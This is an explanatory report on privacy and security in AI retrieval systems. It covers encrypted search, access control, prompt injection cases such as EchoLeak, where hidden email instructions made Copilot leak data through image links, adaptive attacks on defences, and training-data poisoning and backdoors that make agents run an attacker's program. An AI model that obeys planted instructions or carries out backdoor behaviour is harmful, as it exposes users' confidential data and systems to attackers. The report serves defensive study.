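An approach that takes much less computation reveals approximate distances to the server but not the embeddings. The client multiplies every embedding by a secret number s and adds a little noise, controlled by a parameter β. Two distances that differ by more than β are certain to keep their order.

*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses s = 3 and β = 0.2. In the hospital example, the distances from the query "heart attack" to the three notes are 0.14, 0.51 and 0.92. Encryption turns these into 0.42, 1.53 and 2.77, each shifted by at most 0.3, so the infarction note is still the closest. The server can use an ordinary search method, and encrypting 128 embeddings took 15 milliseconds.

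The older form of this encryption also preserves the distances between stored notes, so the server could see which patients have similar records before anyone searches. Ye and colleagues added more noise to stored embeddings than to queries to blur those distances. Their scheme reduced vec2text's BLEU score, which measures matching word sequences, from 83.0 to 12.4 out of 100. Word overlap fell less, from an F1 score of 0.95 to 0.49.

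That test did not include an attacker who first approximately undoes the encryption. Many embeddings have a length of exactly 1, so an attacker can estimate s to within the noise by measuring the length of an encrypted embedding. The attacker can then divide by s and try to remove the noise, so the scheme seems weaker than its BLEU score suggests.

### Five systems compared

*Private Web Search with Tiptoe*, by Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, presents a private search engine for public web pages. It relies only on cryptography for privacy, not on hardware enclaves or an assumption that servers do not collude. Tiptoe groups similar pages into clusters. The client picks the cluster closest to its query, the servers compute encrypted scores, and the client fetches the web address of the best match through private information retrieval (PIR). According to Stanford's *PIR 3* lecture slides,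 each query takes 145 core-seconds of computation, and the results cannot compete with those of ordinary search. Hua and colleagues attribute the weaker results to searching only a single cluster.

Wally also searches a public collection by cluster but depends on having many users. It collects their queries over a period and mixes in fake ones, so the server sees only a noisy count of how often each cluster is queried. Differential privacy limits what this count reveals.

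PACMANN moves the search to the client, which walks through an HNSW-like graph and fetches each part it visits by PIR. Preprocessing makes each fetch more efficient but requires the client to download and store additional data.

Compass and MESS let an owner search its own data on an untrusted cloud. Compass puts an HNSW graph inside oblivious RAM, so the server cannot see the path a search takes through the graph, but each search requires many exchanges between client and server. *MESS* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the server search a noisy index instead. The client turns each embedding, including the query's, into a string of bits and flips some at random. The server builds ordinary graphs from the data strings, finds the strings closest to the noisy query and returns the corresponding encrypted candidates. The client decrypts them and ranks them by their exact embeddings.

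The blurring pushes some good matches far down the list. MESS therefore keeps 64 graphs and puts each item into 16 of them with fresh random flips, so a match that ranks low in one graph can rank high in another. On a standard collection, recall rose from 57.0% with one copy per item to 95.7% with 16.

| System | What the server can learn about a search | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tiptoe | Neither the query nor the results | 360 million pages: 45 servers, 2.7 seconds and 57 MiB per query |
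| Wally | Noisy counts of cluster use | Needs many users at once |
| PACMANN | Neither the query nor the pieces fetched | 100 million vectors: 59.6 GB to set up, 2.9 GB stored by each client, 399 MB of upkeep per query |
| Compass | Neither the query nor the records touched | 8.8 million passages: 0.6 seconds locally, 7.8 seconds over a slow link, 227 MB per query |
| MESS | A blurred query, the route through the graphs and the candidates | 8.8 million passages: 0.13 seconds locally, 6.0 seconds over a slow link, 18 MB per query |

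Cui and colleagues measured both Compass and MESS. *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (Kurilenko, 2026) gives Compass's own published time for the same passages as about 1.3 seconds, so the network and settings greatly affect the result. The times for Tiptoe and PACMANN come from other machines and collections, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

MESS is fast, but its guarantee is weaker. If the client flips each bit with 10% probability, a bit that differs between two notes can change the odds of what the server sees by a factor of 9. Two notes that differ in ten bits in each of 16 graphs can change the odds by a factor of 9^160, a number with 153 digits. Hua and colleagues therefore call its formal guarantee almost null. This calculation assumes that the server can tell which 16 entries belong to the same note, which MESS makes harder by giving each graph its own codes and keys.

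### A shortlist, then encrypted scores

Encrypted scoring becomes practical if a less computationally demanding step first reduces millions of documents to a shortlist. Kurilenko's system scores 100 candidates against an encrypted query in 0.22 seconds of server time, but the client sends the list of candidates unencrypted. Kurilenko found that these lists made separate requests almost perfectly linkable and revealed part of the query's neighbourhood.

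Hua and colleagues' protocol also blurs the shortlist. It is designed for the fourth situation, in which a provider such as the medical publisher serves its own collection to outside users. Before any search, the provider encrypts each document with a separate key and stores a 256-bit code next to the document's embedding. A trained model produces these codes so that similar texts share most of their bits. A search then runs as follows.

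1. **Randomised code.** The user's computer calculates 256 numbers for the query, adds random noise and sends only their signs as bits. If four of the numbers are 0.6, −0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, the noise is much more likely to flip the sign of −0.1 than of 0.7.
2. **Shortlist.** The provider counts how many bits this code has in common with each document's code and keeps, say, the 2,000 closest documents. It still checks the whole collection, but comparing unencrypted bits is fast.
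3. **Encrypted reranking.** The user's computer sends the exact query embedding under homomorphic encryption. The provider computes an encrypted dot product for each document on the shortlist and returns the scores.
4. **Selection.** The user's computer decrypts the scores and picks the best ten documents.
5. **Key transfer.** The provider sends all 2,000 documents in encrypted form. By oblivious transfer, the user gets the keys to the chosen ten and cannot open the rest. The provider can bill for ten documents without knowing which they were.

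The shortlist can be crude. For the question "Who made the poppies at Tower of London?", the closest codes belonged to passages about 10 Downing Street, Anzac Day and the Eiffel Tower. The passage naming the artist came 1,439th on a shortlist of 3,000, and encrypted reranking moved it to fifth.

### Quality and speed

Hua and colleagues measured quality by NDCG@10, which scores how well the ten highest-ranked results match human judgements of relevance. With noise at ε = 64 and a shortlist of 2,000, the protocol kept 99.4% of the quality of an unprotected search through the whole collection, averaged over three collections and two embedding models. With a shortlist of 3,000, a language model using the results answered 50.0% of 500 questions exactly right, the same as with unprotected search.

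Search quality depended on the type of noise. Flipping every bit with the same probability, at a nominal ε of 16, kept only 5.7% of the quality, even with 3,000 candidates. Two methods that add noise to the underlying numbers rather than the bits kept 99.2% at the same nominal ε with shorter candidate lists, although the definitions of ε differ somewhat.

On the collection of 2.68 million passages, the protection added 0.38 seconds, or 6.5%, to the 5.75 seconds a full RAG answer took. Most of the 5.75 seconds was spent writing an answer of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. The search alone became about 40 times slower, since unprotected retrieval took only 9 milliseconds. The test used a fast 10-gigabit connection and 128 processor threads on the provider's side. Over a 100-megabit connection, a search through one million passages took 0.82 seconds.

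### What the provider still learns

The provider sees who is searching, when they search, the noisy code and the shortlist. It owns the documents, so it can read everything on the shortlist. Hua and colleagues compared how much an attacker could infer from the noisy code with how much they could infer from a plain embedding.

| What the attacker tries to find | Plain embedding | Code without noise | Code with noise, ε = 64 |
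|---|---|---|---|
| Text close to the original (success rate) | 92% | 59% | 25% |
| Topic (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Positive or negative opinion (F1) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Author among 50 candidates (F1) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The noise makes reconstructing the query much harder but hardly hides its topic, because the design requires queries on different topics to produce different shortlists. A publisher could tell that a hospital is asking about heart failure but might not learn which drug it is asking about. To hide the topic as well, the protocol would need to perform cryptographic computation over the whole collection.

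The formal guarantee is also weak at this setting. It covers two queries whose codes would differ by about one bit, and even then it allows the odds to change by a factor of e^64, or about 6 × 10^27. Hua and colleagues reply that the 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61 and that attacks can fail even where the formal limit is loose. The evidence that the protocol protects queries therefore comes mainly from the attacks they tried. A stricter ε of 32 kept 96.9% of the quality with 3,000 candidates.

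Each exact score also reveals some information about the provider's embeddings. In the earlier example, a user who learns that a document scores 5 for the query (2, 1) and 1 for the query (1, 0) can solve two equations to find its embedding, (1, 3). For an embedding of 768 numbers, this takes 768 suitable queries that all put the document on the shortlist. Hua and colleagues limit the number of scores per account, but this does not stop someone who opens many accounts. Their protocol also assumes an honest-but-curious provider, so it would not detect false search results.

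### Topics from records that appear together

A server that cannot read the documents may still learn their topics from the access pattern. *More Than You Expect!*, from November 2026, presents an attack called SAGE that needs only the identifiers of the records each query returns. Records with similar meanings tend to appear in the same results, so the server can group them without decrypting anything.

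Suppose a server stores seven encrypted medical records and sees five queries.

| Query | Records returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 |

SAGE links two records with a weight equal to the number of queries that returned both, divided by the number that returned at least one of them.

- Queries 1 and 2 returned both record 1 and record 2, and query 3 returned only record 2. The weight is 2/3.
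- Queries 4 and 5 returned both record 5 and record 6, and no query returned just one of them. The weight is 1.
- Only query 5 returned both record 4 and record 5, while queries 2, 3 and 4 returned one of them. The weight is 1/4.

The strong links form two groups, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, with weak links between them. The links alone don't reveal what either group is about. If the server learns from another source that record 2 concerns cardiology and record 6 dermatology, it can spread these labels along the links to the other records. It can then give each query the most common label among the records that query returned. Query 5 returned one cardiology record and two dermatology records, so it was probably about skin disease.

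The experiments used news articles (AG News), questions from the public (Yahoo Answers), medical exam questions (MedMCQA) and photographs (CIFAR-100). The attacker watched 2,000 queries that each returned 100 records. In one version the attacker knew the labels of 1% of the records, and in the other only roughly how common each category was.

| Collection | Categories | Records labelled correctly, 1% of labels known | Queries labelled correctly, 1% of labels known | Records labelled correctly, only category sizes known | Always guessing the largest category |
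|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 66.9% | 45.1% |
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 64.9% | 63.6% | 36.1% | 31.8% |
| MedMCQA | 21 | 47.0% | 52.5% | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 27.8% | 20.3% | 1.9% | 5.3% |

When the attacker knew a few labels, the attack beat simple guessing on every collection. When the attacker knew only the category sizes, the attack did worse on the medical questions and the photographs than always guessing the largest category. Many of the groups in those two collections were still meaningful, but the attacker could not tell which name belonged to which group.

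An attacker could realistically know a few labels in some cases. For example, an encrypted database of research papers might keep the papers' public identifiers, which anyone can use to look up their subjects. A hospital's internal record numbers would be harder to match. The attacker also has to know the list of categories, and the method gives each record only one, although a real patient may have both heart disease and a rash. Longer observation helps, but 100 queries were enough for 80.0% accuracy on the news articles.

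Distance-preserving encryption barely reduced the accuracy of the SAGE attack. In a test with Quiver, a search system that supports this encryption, the encryption's noise made searches miss between 23% and 31% of the true nearest records, but the attack's accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points when 1% of labels were known. Replacing each identifier with a fixed pseudonym does not help either, because the same records still appear together.

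The attack does not work against systems that hide which records a query accesses, such as Compass. Changing the identifiers regularly might be a defence that needs fewer resources. In a simulation where the server could not link old identifiers to new ones, the attack's accuracy fell substantially if the attacker recognised its known records only before the first change, but stayed much higher if the attacker could recognise them again after every change. A real server might also link the renamed records through other metadata.

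## Access control and planted instructions in AI search

Many organisations trust the server that runs their AI search but not every user or every document. At a hospital, for example, a cardiologist and a billing clerk may use the same assistant but have different access to patient notes. The assistant also searches letters and emails from outside, some of which may come from hostile senders.

### One query through the assistant

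Suppose a cardiologist asks, "Which of my patients had side effects from the new drug? Email the list to Dr Lee." The assistant handles this in six steps.

1. The login system establishes who is asking and which groups that person belongs to.
2. A permission check determines which notes those groups may read.
3. Vector search finds the permitted chunks closest to the question.
4. The software joins the question, the chunks and the hospital's standing instructions into one input for the model.
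5. The model writes an answer.
6. The model requests a tool call, here an email to Dr Lee, and the software carries it out.

Vector search ranks notes by how well they match the question, which has nothing to do with who may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, therefore add a second condition. The search may return document d to user u for query q only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

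where θ is a minimum relevance score and P is the organisation's access policy. They tested this on 300 synthetic documents from finance, engineering and legal departments that shared one system. Without the permission check, 98% to 100% of questions aimed at another department's documents returned at least one forbidden chunk. With the check, none did, and searches took about 19 milliseconds longer.

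This result assumes that the documents are labeled correctly and that no attacker controls the server. The check also has to run on that server, because a tampered app on a user's laptop could skip it. In the test, moving the whole loop of model and tool calls to the server made answers about 3 seconds slower.

Step 6 needs its own check because assistants may call tools with their own account instead of the user's. An assistant whose account can open every mailbox might open one that the cardiologist can't.

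### Filtering before or after the search

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce permissions.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata filtering | Each chunk carries access labels, and the search covers only chunks that match the user's rights | A change of permissions affects every chunk of a document |
| Separate collections | Each group searches its own index | Shared documents need copies, and the number of indexes grows quickly |
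| Filtering after the search | The search covers everything, and software drops forbidden chunks before the model sees them | A single failed filter exposes forbidden text |

Filtering after the search can also lose good results, because forbidden chunks may fill the whole list before the filter removes them. To allow for this, Arceo and Narsing's system fetched five times as many chunks as it needed. It leaked no forbidden text, but it found fewer of the permitted results that belonged in the top five as the database grew: all of them with 100 chunks, 10% with 1,000, and 0.2% with 50,000.

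Even a filter that removes every note a user isn't allowed to read can allow membership inference, which means the user can work out that certain notes exist. For example, if a search for a neighbour's name and "heart failure" reports "4 results, 3 hidden", the user learns that three hidden notes match the search.

Rankings can also leak private information. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that raised a document's score if it mentioned the same people or things as other documents in the results. The system removed other users' documents only after scoring, so one user's scores depended on another user's private files. The order of results stayed the same in the test, but a stronger boost could have changed it. The corrected version removes other users' documents before scoring.

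Permissions also become outdated. If the hospital restricts a note that its software has split into 40 chunks, it has to update 40 labels, and any chunk it misses stays searchable under the old rules. Similarly, in a long conversation, the model's input may still contain notes that the user has since lost the right to read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes systems that check permissions a second time, just before retrieved text enters the model's input.

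Ordinary software seems better at access checks than AI. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reviews an experiment in which an AI filter that judged what each role should see had an F1 score of 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. In another experiment, letting the database engine enforce the rules cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

### Summaries of restricted text

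Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files. Customers can label emails as confidential and forbid Copilot to process them. In early 2026, a code error let Copilot Chat summarise such emails anyway if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers first reported the problem on 21 January.

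Microsoft says nobody received a summary of a message they could not already open, CPO Magazine reports. TahawulTech reports that the notice also appeared on a support site for England's National Health Service, which told the BBC that the error had exposed no patient information.

Access control is harder when a user is allowed to know only part of a document. A receptionist needs to know when a patient's appointment is but not what it is for. If both facts are in the model's input, the model has to withhold the reason for the appointment. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested this with Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. When its instructions stated the disclosure rules, its leakage rate was 46.5%. Having the same model filter its answer reduced the rate to 33.8%, and using the stronger GPT-5.1 as the filter reduced it to 10.4%. Training the Qwen model for the task worked best, at 6.3%.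 That is still high for medical records, so it is safer to keep forbidden text out of the model's input.

An assistant can also appear discreet because its search is poor. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether personal assistants withhold their owner's secrets from other people, and found that they did so mostly because they failed to find the secrets. One keyword-based system left the relevant conversation out of its top ten results for 76.7% of the questions. Better search could therefore make such an assistant leak more.

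### Links in a knowledge graph

Some assistants combine vector search with a knowledge graph, a network that links documents to the people, organisations and things they mention. Suppose the cardiologist's search returns a permitted note that mentions Dr Lee. The software looks up Dr Lee in the graph, follows the links to other documents and adds them to the model's input. The permission check covered only the first note, so the added documents might include a confidential complaint about Dr Lee.

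Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this happens.

| Collection | Queries that leaked: vector search only | With graph links | With a permission check at every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic company documents | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 50,000 Enron emails | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 887 sections of company filings | 0% | 9% | 0% |

Even without an attack, 334 of 350 ordinary questions on the synthetic documents brought in forbidden material, on average 16 of about 110 items. Removing the deliberately shared names barely reduced the leaks, because the software had also linked documents through dates and sums of money. A better embedding model raised the share of ordinary questions that did this from 95.4% to 99.4%, because it found more relevant notes with more links to follow. The additional permission checks took less than a millisecond.

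Forbidden material in the input does not always reach the answer. On the Enron emails, Thornton reported a rate for leaked names in answers of 0.08 for GPT-5.2 and 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Liu, Zhang and Wang found in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that graph search may leak less of the original text to an attacker but reveals much more about which people and things are connected.

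### Separating users' embeddings by geometry

Another approach builds permissions into the embeddings. A trusted server applies a secret transformation to each group's embeddings before storing them in an outside database, and transforms that group's queries the same way. A search then ranks the group's own notes first without access labels.

One version adds extra numbers to each embedding. With two groups, every cardiology embedding might end in (M, 0) and every dermatology embedding in (0, M). Let s be the original similarity between a query and a note, from −1 to 1. After rescaling, a cardiology query scores (s + M²)/(1 + M²) with a cardiology note and s/(1 + M²) with a dermatology note. If M² = 3, the least similar cardiology note scores (−1 + 3)/4 = 0.5, while the most similar dermatology note scores 1/4 = 0.25. Any M² above 2 ranks every note from the query's group above every note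 from the other group.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested three published protection methods and a combination of two of them on 3,600 medical documents under nine access policies. Without protection, every search returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of the retrieved chunks were forbidden. Every method reduced both figures to zero.

However, the methods did not keep the embeddings secret. To preserve similarities, they have to change all of a group's embeddings in nearly the same way, and an attacker can learn the pattern from examples. If an attacker knows that a secret rotation turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0), they can work out that it turns (0.8, 0.6) into (−0.6, 0.8). They can also reverse the rotation for any stored embedding.

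The tests used embeddings of 384 to 1,024 numbers. An attacker with 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed embeddings could recover other embeddings well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the correct top-ten results. Inversion attacks could then turn the recovered embeddings back into text. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, the attacker could also forge queries that retrieved another group's notes.

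Without any pairs, the database provider could work out almost perfectly which stored embeddings belonged to the same group. This works because text embeddings cluster around a common average, and each secret transformation moves that cluster to a different place.

An ordinary user would struggle to get pairs from a group they do not belong to. Nouyep and colleagues assume the provider helps, so their test measures how much protection remains after a partial leak. They suggest that the trusted server authenticate every query and change the secret transformations regularly.

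### Poisoned documents

Permissions control who can read a document but do not ensure that its contents are true. An attacker who can add documents to a hospital's collection might plant one with a false drug dose. The attack works only if the search retrieves that document for a relevant question and its text then causes the model to give the false dose.

In PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack, the attacker writes passages that meet both conditions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that planting five passages per question produced the attacker's chosen answer for 97% of the target questions in one standard collection. The attacker had chosen those questions in advance. Other attacks target whole topics, so the attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask.

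A poisoned document usually stops affecting answers once the hospital deletes it, unless an agent has stored the false information in its long-term memory. Poisoned training data persists because it changes the model itself.

Defenders can act before or after retrieval. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 describe attacks that begin with planted content, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on protecting the collection, for example by verifying where documents come from. Many other defences look for passages that seem unusual, which works less well as planted text becomes more fluent. The survey also found that few designers had tested their defences against attackers who knew how those defences worked.

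Combining vector search with keyword search makes retrieval harder to manipulate. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 posts about computer security and found the combination effective against passages that an algorithm had optimised for vector search. A well-written false passage that uses the expected keywords may still be retrieved.

RobustRAG limits the influence of each passage by processing passages separately and then combining the results. If eight of ten passages support the correct dose, two planted ones cannot outvote them. Under limited poisoning, RobustRAG guaranteed correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions but only 31–38% of open questions. The guarantee requires good evidence to outweigh the bad, so it offers little help with a rare disease that only one genuine document covers.

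### Indirect prompt injection

A document can also contain instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants text that the model follows as if it came from the user or developer. A referral letter might include a sentence telling the assistant to add other patients' details to its answer. The attacker needs no account at the hospital. The permission check lets those details through because the doctor who asked the question is allowed to read them.

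The name recalls SQL injection, the flaw that exposed McKinsey's assistant, but databases have a reliable defence against that. A programmer can send the database a fixed command, such as "find the patient whose name is [blank]", and supply the user's text separately. The database treats the text as a name even if it looks like a command.

A language model has no such enforced boundary. The hospital's instructions, the doctor's question and the referral letter reach the model as one sequence of text, and any part can influence what it writes next. Developers can mark the letter as untrusted, but the model may still follow instructions in it.

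### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal confidential data by sending an employee one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email then made Copilot put confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app loaded the image automatically, which sent the text to the attacker without a click.

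Microsoft had several safeguards against this. A classifier checked for planted instructions but missed them in an email that read like ordinary business correspondence. A filter removed outside links but missed one format. The app loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request.

The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

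Similar flaws appeared before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw that required the victim to click a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. ShadowLeak, from 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data went out from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers could have missed the theft. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (June 2026) reported another Copilot flaw, since fixed, that combined prompt injection with crafted links and could expose emails and authentication codes.

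### Attackers who adapt

Developers have tried to make models ignore planted instructions by adding warnings to the input, training models on examples of attacks, or using classifiers to detect attacks. Many of these defences looked almost perfect when their designers tested them on a fixed list of known attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt. Some targeted prompt injection, and others targeted jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. An automated attacker tried a text, then used the defended system's response to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also competed to break defences by hand. None of the defences was robust, and most failed more than 90% of the time.

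Testing against a fixed set of known attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Spotlighting marks parts of the input so the model can tell trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack on prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's own, so repeating the user's request did not help. Training on past attacks did not produce a robust defence either.

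These attackers had plenty of computing power and many attempts. Someone who sends a single email to a hospital has fewer chances, but can first practise on their own subscription to the same product. The results date from October 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to models in late 2026.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts what planted text can affect even if it fools a model. Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to email Dr Lee the discharge date from a patient's latest letter.

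1. A "privileged" model sees only the doctor's request. It writes a short program that finds the letter, extracts the date and emails it to Dr Lee's address in the staff directory.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the letter and returns the date. It cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks these records against the hospital's rules and allows or blocks the action.

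An instruction in the letter cannot add a step or a recipient, because the privileged model never reads the letter. But it could make the quarantined model return a diagnosis instead of a date. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the models does not prevent this kind of manipulation, which is why CaMeL also tracks each value. If Dr Lee is not allowed to read the letter, the rules can block the email regardless of what the quarantined model returned.

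*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test with simulated office tasks, while completing a similar share of the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure than spotlighting or prompt sandwiching but completes somewhat fewer tasks. A good AgentDojo score is weak evidence by itself, because spotlighting also nearly defeated the test's standard attacks before Nasr and colleagues adapted them. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that the wording of an attack cannot change a program that already exists.

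The design is less suited to tasks where the plan has to depend on untrusted text, such as when a doctor says "follow the instructions in this referral letter". Someone also has to write the rules, and a rule that lets any employee receive any note would protect very little.

### Least privilege and confirmation

Least privilege means giving an assistant only the access it needs for the current task. EchoLeak depended on an outside email, access to internal files, a model that followed the email's instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped it. Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its business assistant by making links unclickable, which removed the way to send data out. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside emails from Copilot in some situations, but a hospital assistant that cannot read outside letters is much less useful.

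Human confirmation can stop a harmful action if the person sees exactly what the assistant will send and to whom. A confirmation button for emails would not have helped in EchoLeak, because nobody chose to send anything. Confirmation has to cover every way data can leave the system, including images that load automatically. It works best for rare, serious actions, since a clerk who approves fifty routine emails a day will soon stop reading them.

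### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that designs like CaMeL will lose less usefulness as models get better at planning and writing code. It also applies the design to groups of cooperating agents, where planted text could otherwise spread from one agent to the next. On this view, developers can solve prompt injection through system design, without a model that recognises every attack.

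Reddy and Gujral are less optimistic because natural language, unlike a database command, has no fixed format that software could check. They recommend several layers of protection and constant testing. Nasr and colleagues point to a decade of research on image classifiers, in which simple variants of known attacks regularly broke published defences. They argue that designers need much stronger tests before claiming to have a robust defence, but they do not argue that such a defence is impossible.

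The two views mostly concern different parts of the problem. Ordinary software can enforce limits on actions, so a hospital could guarantee that no letter causes its assistant to add a recipient to an email. No comparable guarantee exists for the text of an answer, because an assistant has to read a hostile letter to summarise it, and the letter may cause it to write something false.

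## Poisoned training data and malicious model files

Most of what goes into a model comes from people the hospital doesn't know. Poisoned training data and malicious code hidden in model files are harder to remove than a letter planted in the search index, because the hospital has to replace the model and perhaps clean every machine that loaded it.

| Ingredient | Who can insert something | What might reveal it |
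|---|---|---|
| Text from the public web | Anyone who can post a comment, edit Wikipedia or buy an expired web address | Filters, or a comparison of the same page at two dates |
| Shared datasets | The uploader, and contractors who write or label examples | A record of who supplied each example |
| Downloaded base model | Its developer, or an intruder who swaps the files | A signature reveals a swap, but not a flaw from training |
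| Software packages | Their maintainers, or someone who takes over a maintainer's account | Signatures and malware scans |

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that attackers have already exploited some of these weaknesses. In a draft proposal for an internet standard, Sharif cites a compromised Python package, downloaded 97 million times a month, that intercepted credentials for AI services in March 2026.

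### From a web comment to a training corpus

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it copied from the web by automated crawlers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a stranger's comment would reach a pretraining dataset. They replaced comments in stored copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

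- 3.4% of 181,857 pages had a comment section.
- The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
- 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters for language, quality and other features.

Multiplying these gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The attacker may need to try more, because some sites block bots in ways that a stored page does not show. Advertisements are a poor way to insert poisoned text because the extracted text does not include them.

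### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, a poisoned hospital model might summarise notes correctly but omit penicillin allergies whenever a note contains the phrase "per regional protocol". To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. The rest of the data still teaches the model to behave normally.

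Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible triggers even if the trigger is only three tokens long.

### A fixed share or a fixed number

Researchers long assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same share requires more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The comparison below uses the average length of their poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens.

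| Model size (number of weights) | Training data | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. If the attack worked, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text when the trigger was absent. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

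The result also held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. In this case, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

The researchers chose gibberish output, which is a nuisance, partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for harder behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive safety training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

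### What survives later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models as agents that type commands on a user's computer. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text and taught the models to download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. All later training used clean data: example answers, human preferences, and then practice on command-line tasks.

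One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size (number of weights) | File path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
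| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poison worked best when documents stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a software change. When the documents showed conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the success rate with the file path at the largest size was 3.2%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

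These attacks used far more poison than the 250 documents in the earlier study. In a single run with the rare characters and only 2,500 short documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. Harder behaviours therefore seem to need more poison, although even a rare success could matter to an attacker with many targets.

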